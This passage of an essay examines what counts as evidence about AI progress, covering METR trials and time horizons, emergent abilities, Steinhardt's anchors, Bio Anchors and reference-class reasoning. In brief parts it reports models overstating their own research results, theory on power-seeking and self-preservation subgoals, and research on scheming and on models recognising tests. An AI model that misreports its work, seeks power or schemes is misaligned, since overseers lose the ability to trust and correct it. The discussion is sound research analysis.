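One way to avoid artificial tasks is to measure whether AI makes people more productive. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers expected the tools to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

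METR began a second study later in 2025. Developers returning from the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. The study also had a selection problem, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) also found it hard to time people running several AI agents at once.

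Citing the first trial against the scaling premise assumes that the time AI saves experts is a good measure of its capability. Someone who accepts the premise could object that participants were still learning to use the tools, or that experts need the least help with familiar code. They could also object that the trial measured capability at one moment, whereas the premise is about growth. That is true of the first trial alone, but the two studies together are evidence of growth, though only weak evidence because of the problems with the second.

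METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, includes a check on whether benchmark scores reflect useful work. In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real software problems, and a fix counts as successful if it passes a set of tests. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. The benchmark therefore overstates how useful the agents are, at least without human feedback or more effort to elicit good work. But it overstates their rate of improvement only if maintainers reject a growing share of passing fixes as scores rise. If that share stays at about half, the number of useful fixes grows as fast as the number of passing ones.

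AI companies now publish data on their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks are much closer than benchmark tasks to the work that matters for AI progress, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

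Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company as much. The 2025 trial supports this caution, since its developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

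### Failures on easy and open-ended tasks

Sceptics often point to things AI still can't do. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and other Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for those five models fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text ones.

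This shows, as Kelly and colleagues intended, that models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest. Whether it bears on future growth depends on the kind of failure. A 97% success rate would fall to 86% over five tries if errors were random, but would stay at 97% if a model always failed the same questions. The drop therefore suggests that many errors are lapses, or depend on small details of the question, and are not permanent gaps. The result for vision is more useful to a sceptic, because one of the main recent methods of improvement has helped relatively little there.

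Open-ended research is a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Their scores are therefore much weaker evidence of whether AI can invent something new, even though they came from the same test.

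METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which AI and human effort produce the same progress. AI is the better value only below that amount. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

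A sceptic can cite how little the best models gained, and a believer can cite that earlier models gained nothing, without either rejecting the test. Their dispute would become one about relevance if, for example, the believer said that failures at research are always temporary and never count against the premise. The believer would then have no reason to count later successes on the same tests in its favour.

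METR's newest tasks include some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the results and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

### Computing power and algorithms

Instead of model capabilities, researchers can examine the inputs to AI development and ask whether their supply will last. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps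 the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

These numbers weaken one popular argument for the scaling premise and strengthen another. If capabilities had grown mainly because of larger training runs, a forecaster could estimate future progress from the data centres under construction. If algorithms matter more, the forecaster has to predict discoveries, which is harder, but a shortage of chips or money would slow progress less.

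In late 2024, some observers took the absence of large new models as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Bloomberg reported delays to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and The Information reported that OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 was disappointing. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a different explanation from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, found that it performed well, and used it to generate training data for a smaller, cheaper model. Inferring from missing releases that scaling has failed requires assuming that companies release the best models they can build, which was false if SemiAnalysis was right.

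The argument returned in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Some people concluded that scaling no longer worked. Others replied that OpenAI lacked the spare chips for a run a hundred times larger and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. OpenAI's pretraining loss later fell, and pretraining has started to improve quickly again, which fits the second explanation better.

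AI itself may have become an important input, as METR concluded from its investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the reasoning, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

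Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said that the report "is missing too much". Readers must rely mainly on METR's judgement and assume that it interpreted the redacted evidence well. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

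### How to accept every number and reject the evidence

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is an unusually clear example of a dispute over relevance. It responds to a METR chart from earlier in 2026 on which the best model had reached 16 hours. Marcus has criticisms of how METR made the chart, but assumes for the sake of argument that it was done carefully. He gives three reasons why the chart still does not show that AI is approaching broad superintelligence: it requires only 50% success, it covers only software, and it does not show what caused the improvement.

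The first reason is the weakest as an objection to the scaling premise. Anyone who wants dependable AI should care a great deal about the difference between 50% and 99% success. But METR also publishes a version of the chart for 80% success. The 80% threshold lowers the estimate of what AI can do today, but even Witkin acknowledges that the estimate grows at a similar rate. Marcus is right that nobody has a comparable chart for 99%.

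The restriction to software is a more serious objection, but only if the premise is about everything people do with their minds, rather than just software tasks as in the precise version given earlier. In that case, the chart supports the premise only to the extent that progress in software goes together with progress elsewhere. Marcus doubts that it does, because code is much easier to check automatically than most other work.

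The third reason also depends on what the premise means. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from combining models with tools such as code interpreters, not from making the models larger. If he is right, the chart would support the scaling premise only in its wider sense, which includes better algorithms and tools. Two people could agree about every measurement and its cause, and still disagree about whether the chart is relevant, because they have different premises in mind.

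The same evidence can support one claim about AI progress more strongly than another. In *Updates from METR report*, the forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) considers what METR's investigation at Anthropic implies for two claims. He updates strongly towards the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He updates only moderately towards the claim that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any acceleration, but the shortage might still become serious later.

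People sometimes disagree about whether whole categories of data are relevant. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. One of Hanania's critics had cited exponential growth on several benchmarks, including METR's. Using market data against the scaling premise assumes that investors and customers would already have noticed if capabilities were about to grow enormously, and using benchmarks to support it assumes that the tests track useful ability.

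### Emergent abilities

In a dispute from 2022 and 2023, by contrast, both sides accepted largely the same results as relevant. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues found similar jumps in many other tasks. If abilities can appear this suddenly, safety tests on today's models may give little warning about the next ones.

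Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scoring rule requires the whole answer to be right, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

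| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Steady improvement can look like a sudden leap when the scoring rule is all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gave partial credit, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable rule.

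Wei and colleagues had already looked at this possibility and found that, on some tasks, pretraining-style loss improved steadily in small models whose answers were still no better than chance. So the two groups agreed on much of the data and on its value as evidence about how abilities grow. Their dispute was mainly about interpretation, because they disagreed about whether to describe the growth as sudden.

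Both groups were partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying ability. But an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since one wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof. In 2024, Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Smooth improvement in loss has also not made particular abilities easy to predict. OpenAI says it was not clear in advance that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at the levels of loss where they did.

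Claims that AI progress is exponential, or that it is slowing down, require a scale on which each extra unit is an equal improvement, as each degree is on the Celsius scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale. If that is right, the word "sudden" has no definite meaning for capability in general. People can still ask whether a system will pass a particular threshold on a particular test, which is another reason to state the scaling premise in terms of such thresholds.

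### Disputes that mix the two kinds

Most current disputes are partly about which data are relevant and partly about how to interpret them. The argument over Anthropic's acceleration is partly about which models to include. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built its Mythos model, and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change. Zvi thinks that account is untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included. Internal models are clearly relevant to a premise about what AI can do, but outsiders can't check their scores.

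People who agree on which models to include can still fit different trends to their scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with no trend lines, with only public models and with only Anthropic's Opus models. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data quite well. This interpretation differs from METR's on the size and timing of the acceleration, and scores from the next few models should help to settle the dispute.

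Naam prefers data on real work, and the dispute with users of METR's chart at first seems to be only about relevance. Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for flawed tasks and tools. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

But part of the disagreement, including the part about how fast AI is improving, comes from the choice of 80%, as a rough calculation with OpenAI's own numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of completing a task which takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β), where H is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting three and six hours. The success rates that OpenAI reported then imply:

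| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The length of task that AI agents complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, while the length they complete 80% of the time would take about 18 months to double. The calculation fits a curve to only two points for each month and extends it to much shorter tasks, so the exact figures are very uncertain. Still, the same data can support claims of both rapid and slow growth, because agents got much better at long tasks, which they had usually failed, but hardly any better at completing short tasks reliably.

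Someone who accepts OpenAI's internal data but rejects METR's chart still has to decide which success rate matters. For a safety argument about AI doing research, 50% may be enough if people or programs can easily tell good results from bad ones and try again. Where mistakes are serious or hard to detect, 80% may be far too low. Even at 50%, the horizon on real work is about two hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. This difference again raises the question of which data are relevant, and researchers would have to compare the two sets of tasks to find its cause.

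## Can theory, history and thought experiments count as evidence about systems not yet built?

All of those data come from existing systems, and researchers disagree about what could support a claim about systems that don't exist yet. Some mainly trust observations and theories that have passed tests. Others expect advanced systems to differ in kind from today's, so they think present data could mislead and rely more on abstract reasoning. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls these the Engineering and Philosophy approaches.

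The two camps sometimes reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Both expect misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what people intended) to become a bigger problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments. They also worry about different failures. An engineer might study why self-driving cars make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, while a philosopher might expect more data to fix that and worry instead about situations where people could not provide the right data even in principle. According to Steinhardt, people firmly in the Philosophy camp tend to think most Engineering work has no bearing on long-term safety, while those firmly in the Engineering camp find Philosophy confused and ungrounded.

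### The case for empiricism

Some empiricists appeal to David Hume, who held that people learn about causes and effects only from experience. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such a system. On this view, nobody can discover what it would do by analyzing the concept of intelligence. Empiricists also argue from history that no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor, and they cite Hume's warning that something usually happens to upset long chains of reasoning. They conclude that people should be less certain of their predictions and give more weight to experiments on real systems.

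This outlook is compatible with serious concern about AI. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* favours an empirical approach, but says that simple extrapolations suggest AI could match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

Greater uncertainty about a risk doesn't make the risk small. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they see a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a risk estimate of 5% or more, they must already put the risk at 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% or higher. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent system being harmless, so Hume's principle counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

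*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a stricter definition of "evidence", taken from evidence-based policy, which requires results to withstand wide scrutiny and replication. Among the works it criticizes is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that makes much of its case through stories. In one of them, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold. The post's writer took the gold to stand for godlike AI, an impossible goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for alignment. The two readings show that a story can serve opposite conclusions, but they don't show that the argument behind it is wrong.

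The post also criticises predictive models whose numbers come from intuition, comparing them to the spreadsheets city politicians use to justify railway projects. Its third complaint is plainly about relevance. It objects to "evidence mismatch", which means using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. The main example is METR's time horizons, which the post calls "in no way evidence" for progress outside coding, or even for progress in real programming.

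Other critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a theory with evidence behind it. Part of the case for expecting misalignment is that an enormous number of possible goals would fit the training data, and most of them would be bad for people. But an enormous number of functions would also fit an image classifier's training data, and most of them would give absurd answers on new images. Image classifiers work anyway, apparently because training tends to find simple functions that carry over to new cases. So a theorist can't just count possible goals, but has to explain why the simplest goal that fits the training data would be a bad one.

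### The case for theory

Theorists have a good reply to people who trust trends, which is that a trend depends on its causes. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in about 2004, why Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, should stay on the same track for decades after machines matched human intelligence. Human researchers produce Moore's law, so machines that think thousands of times faster ought to change it. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was treating the graph as more fundamental than the people who produced it.

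The alignment researcher Adam Shimi compares the theorists' task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally test their predictions, and engineers try something, see how it fails and repair it. Neither can work directly on an AI system that doesn't exist. Shimi concludes that researchers can still use science and engineering, but have to apply them with more care and borrow other ways of gaining knowledge, for instance from theoretical computer science.

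One of Shimi's examples is convergent subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources would help with almost any final goal, so many different AI systems would pursue them. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for a formal model of decision-making. They showed that if you take any goal in an environment with certain symmetries and rearrange which outcomes it rewards, the best strategy for most of the rearrangements involves seeking power.

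Shimi compares this to a result about the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems. The algorithm is fast in practice, although some inputs make it extremely slow. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained its speed by showing that the bad inputs are so isolated that a little random noise is enough to escape them. Goals that don't reward power-seeking may be similarly rare and easy to miss. But Shimi points out that neither Bostrom nor Turner claims to know how people will pick goals. Applying the theorem to real AI requires an assumption about which goals training tends to produce, and critics of counting arguments dispute that assumption.

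Shimi's account of the orthogonality thesis is more modest. The thesis is that almost any level of competence can go with almost any goal. A very capable AI could therefore understand what humans want without caring about it, which counters the argument that understanding our wishes would lead it to fulfill them. The thesis brings the likelihood ratio of "this system is very capable" for "this system has good goals" closer to 1. That removes a reason for optimism but doesn't make misalignment probable.

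### Steinhardt's middle position

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) tries to persuade empiricists on their own terms to take thought experiments seriously. He starts from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can lead to a change in kind. A small amount of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction. A highway might carry 10,000 cars in 15 minutes but need over an hour for 20,000. Steinhardt calls such changes emergence, whether or not they happen suddenly.

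*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) criticises loose uses of this word. In other sciences, it says, emergence means at least that a system has reorganised in such a way that a new and often shorter description is enough to predict it, without the microscopic details. A new ability alone would not qualify. But Steinhardt's argument doesn't need the stricter meaning. It needs only the claim that larger systems often do things that earlier trends gave no sign of, for which he offers four main examples from the history of AI:

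- **Learning from data.** Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and the method became practical once researchers could afford to store enough text.
- **Deep neural networks.** Simpler algorithms tend to win when data and computing power are scarce. With enough of both, neural networks pulled far ahead and made years of specialised work on translation obsolete.
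- **Learning from a prompt.** Nobody specifically trained GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a few examples, an ability that appeared only at large scale. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters.
- **Grokking.** In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small networks on mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps the networks were perfect on the training examples and hopeless on new ones. At around 100,000 steps they began to improve on new examples, and by a million they were nearly perfect.

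Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If breaks in the trend are becoming more common, that is also a trend, and anyone who extrapolates it should expect more breaks. Extrapolation therefore gives us a reason to doubt its own predictions, and we need something else to supplement it.

A reader objected that all of this evidence came from the Engineering side. The reader said Steinhardt had shown that qualitative changes are hard to predict, but had given no case in which philosophers predicted one better. Steinhardt answered that he was not claiming that either approach was better. He thought most machine-learning researchers give data 95% of the weight and philosophy 5%. He favored weights closer to equal, and put his own at 70 to 30.

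The objection seems right, since the failure of one forecasting method doesn't show that another would have succeeded. But the argument is aimed at people who trust data, so its examples don't have to come from philosophy. A bigger weakness is that four cases chosen by one person are very few for a claim about how often trends break. Steinhardt admits that the list probably suffers from selection bias and favours recent events, though he expects a more careful count to show the same pattern.

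### What a thought experiment can add

If current systems are an incomplete guide to future ones, forecasters also need other guides. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, calls a class of things an "anchor" if they resemble future AI closely enough to suggest predictions about it. One anchor is current machine learning. Another is people, who can do things that AI systems in 2022 could not, such as learning a subject from a single textbook or pursuing a plan for months. The third is the ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that achieves its objective perfectly.

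Asking what an ideal optimiser would do gives some definite answers. A system trained to produce probable text has no built-in reason to tell the truth, so it can be expected to repeat common falsehoods. Researchers have observed this in language models. In a different thought experiment, AI agents do most of their learning while people are using them rather than in training. Their behaviour might then depend less on what developers rewarded and more on whatever drives the agents happened to have, and the change could come quickly.

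Steinhardt acknowledges two flaws in such reasoning. Early thought experiments featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. He adds that treating a neural network as a perfect optimiser ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns weights to the "anchors" he uses to think about future machine learning systems. Current machine learning gets a weight of 4, complex systems (such as brains, economies and ecosystems) 3, and thought experiments 2. Six narrower anchors share a further 1.7, so thought experiments have about 19% of the total. He thinks a ratio of 5 to 1 between current systems and thought experiments, in either direction, is indefensible. One reader found it hard to give weights without a specific question, since future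 systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions are better, but defended the numbers as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements.

A thought experiment can justifiably change a person's probabilities about AI systems, even though it involves no observation of one. Bayes' rule assumes that people have already considered every hypothesis and worked out what each implies. Real people haven't, so a thought experiment can show them an implication they had missed or a possibility they had left out. Whether its assumptions hold for real systems remains an empirical question.

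How much to trust the method therefore depends largely on its track record. Steinhardt says that if one of his three main anchors suggests a hypothesis and he can't firmly rule it out after an hour's thought, there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. Researchers could check the track record by counting how many predictions from thought experiments ten years ago came true. The successes that theorists usually cite are weaker support than such a count, because theorists picked them after the fact and nobody has tallied the failures.

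### The reference class problem

Steinhardt's anchors are reference classes, sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. They raise an old problem in probability theory, because any case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. A man of sixty might be a smoker, a marathon runner and the son of two people who lived to ninety. The proportion who reach eighty differs between these groups, and the statistics don't determine which group to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this reference class problem arises for every major interpretation of probability, not only for the view that probabilities are frequencies.

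Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 40 fast-improving technologies levelled off within a decade, but only one out of four whose progress came mainly from computing did. A forecaster who uses the broad class gives AI a 75% chance of levelling off, while one who uses the narrow class gives it 25%. The narrow class has fewer cases, but they are more similar to AI. Narrowing the class until it contains only AI would leave no past cases to count.

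Both forecasters can accept every fact about all 40 technologies. They disagree about whether the history of, say, aircraft speeds is relevant to AI.

Steinhardt's *Appendix* to the series runs into this problem when discussing how far findings from today's systems will carry over to later ones. Findings in biology often hold across very different organisms, while results in economics often fail to carry over from one setting to another. Machine learning, like both fields, studies complex systems, so a person's confidence in today's experiments as evidence about later systems depends partly on which field they think is the better comparison.

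### The brain as a base rate

A long argument about the human brain shows how the problem arises. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, so he predicted human-level AI around then. He was nearly right about the supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2008.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more elaborate forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. She made several estimates of the computing power needed to train a transformative AI, most of them based on the brain or on evolution, and asked when developers could afford it. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

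*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is Yudkowsky's reply to this tradition. He wrote it as a dialogue in which he invents most of his opponents' lines, so it is not a record of what Moravec or Cotra would have said. His central argument is easier to see in symbols. Let C(t) be the computing power available at time t, k(t) what people know about building AI, and R(k) the computing power they need with that much knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible when:

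C(t) ≥ R(k(t))

Moravec had a good graph of C but none of k, and hardly anybody knew anything about R. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design. Yudkowsky says that one thing can supply a base rate for another only if the two are "sufficiently similar", and that these two designs are not. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, though people know less about how.

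The imaginary Moravec replies that his number is at least some evidence. He argues that evolution is blind, so once engineers have as much computation as evolution needed, they should be able to find a working design. Yudkowsky answers that by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

Another invented character, Humbali, insists that a humble forecaster must move towards a base rate if no better one is available, and that rejecting it is overconfident. Yudkowsky calls this a trap, since it would let people keep using a number after someone had refuted the reasoning behind it. He is right that a base rate should carry no weight if the comparison fails, but Humbali is partly right too. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the comparison is a good guide should let it shape about a fifth of their forecast. A person should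 ignore the number entirely, as Yudkowsky recommends, only if they are almost sure that it is worthless.

Later events proved each side partly right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress from more computing power, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. The choice of biological anchor mattered little, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out and using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the forecast.

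The large error was in the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra said she had spent little time on this estimate, and she relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Her model implied gains of about 30% a year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Alexander explains that progress looks slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, than at the frontier. The forecast therefore failed because of a different linking assumption from the one Yudkowsky attacked most fiercely.

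Because of this and smaller errors, the model predicted that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Growth by a factor of 10¹² takes almost 22 years at the predicted rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Even with guessed inputs, Cotra's model was useful because its assumptions were explicit enough for others to find the bad one, but a reader who trusted its headline estimate in 2020 would probably have been wrong by about twenty years.

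### Does the behaviour of today's models bear on later ones?

In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones, which he calls his biggest disagreement with the Philosophy approach. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a neural network, illustrate this. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, they still affected every neural network, despite major changes in how developers built and trained these networks.

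He also cites the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms, but much of modern molecular biology came out of the group's work. A commenter pointed out that these biologists already knew a lot about the organisms they hoped to understand. An alien who had seen only *E. coli* might infer that Earth's intelligent inhabitants reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are arguably closer to the alien's position. Steinhardt accepts that experiments on a deceptive AI much smarter than people would be unreliable, and thinks the task is to avoid building one.

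People should apply the same standard to evidence from today's models whether it is worrying or reassuring. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that some people who worry about AI update strongly when attempts at alignment fail, but don't want to learn anything from the ways alignment has been easy so far. He suspects that this conflicts with Bayesian reasoning. Carlsmith takes the risk seriously himself, and thinks the strange behaviour of current models in some scenarios is a reason to do so.

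He is right that the two updates have to go together, but they needn't be the same size. Suppose a theorist gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that later systems will be dangerously misaligned, and expects warning signs to be rare in weaker systems. A given test has a 0.10 probability of revealing a warning sign if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. One failed test, meaning one that reveals a sign, has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the theorist's probability from 0.5 to 0.83. One passed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.48.

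But small updates add up if the tests are independent. Ten passes in a row bring the probability down to 0.30, and thirty bring it to 0.07. A theorist who still says 0.5 after thirty passes needs a reason why the updates should not add up. One common reason is that models can sometimes recognise tests, so researchers dispute how much good behaviour in tests shows about behaviour elsewhere.

Standards of evidence matter just as much when researchers report failures in AI systems. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a name for it, though she might have been signing about two things she saw. The psychologist Herbert Terrace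 later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that he was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in the study of scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, are too quick to describe models in human terms, and often lack control conditions or a clear theory of what they are testing. A control might put the model in the same scenario but remove the conflict between its instructions and its developers' wishes. If the model behaves just as badly, a hidden goal is probably not the explanation.

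The people demanding theory also want better experiments. Without an account of what scheming would look like and what else could produce the same behaviour, nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio. Carlsmith's symmetry applies here too, because a transcript of a model behaving well is also an anecdote. A sceptic who rejects anecdotes about scheming shouldn't accept them as evidence of good character.

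### Is there a neutral criterion?

People who expect rapid AI progress can answer the charge that they lack evidence by arguing that sceptics have no neutral criterion for what counts as evidence, as a commenter did in reply to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. Sceptics often complain that AI forecasts have not been peer reviewed, but many peer-reviewed findings have failed to replicate. Benchmarks have flaws, but machine-learning researchers invented them for their own purposes, not to support claims about the near future. And medical researchers use mice and cell cultures that don't reproduce human disease exactly.

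In response, the post's writer conceded that peer review only removes the worst papers, and that the real test of a study is whether it survives criticism and other researchers build on it. They also conceded that METR's conclusions might be correct despite its methods, and that a replication with better methods would support them. The writer accepted that a few rigorous studies provide "some meager evidence", but still maintained that stories and improvised models provide almost none.

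This argument is partly about what "evidence" means. A weak study can fall short of the policy standard for evidence and still be a reason to change a probability slightly. How much evidence a government should require before acting is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of acting or waiting as well as on probabilities.

Even when people agree on what "evidence" means, they still disagree about which data are relevant. The reply that no neutral criterion settles this disagreement is partly right, because sceptics rely on assumptions linking the data to future systems as much as believers do. But the reply would go too far if it meant that nobody may call any evidence bad. Believers in alien visitors could then use it to dismiss doubts about their photographs.

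A criterion that both sides already use would be enough, even if it isn't neutral among all possible views. The comparison with mice suggests one, since medical researchers can count how many treatments that work in animals also work in human trials. A sceptic who accepts mouse studies on that basis can ask METR how often models that succeed on its tasks also succeed on comparable real work. If the rate is as high as it is for mice, the sceptic has to accept the benchmark as some evidence or explain why AI should meet a higher standard than medicine.

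## How can coherence with principles and judgements justify an empirical premise?

A sceptic who trusts mouse studies but gives METR's benchmark no weight should explain the difference, even without new data about AI, because a person's judgements about evidence should fit together under rules they are willing to apply everywhere. Philosophers call the search for this fit reflective equilibrium. They use it mostly in ethics, but it was first developed to answer a question about evidence.

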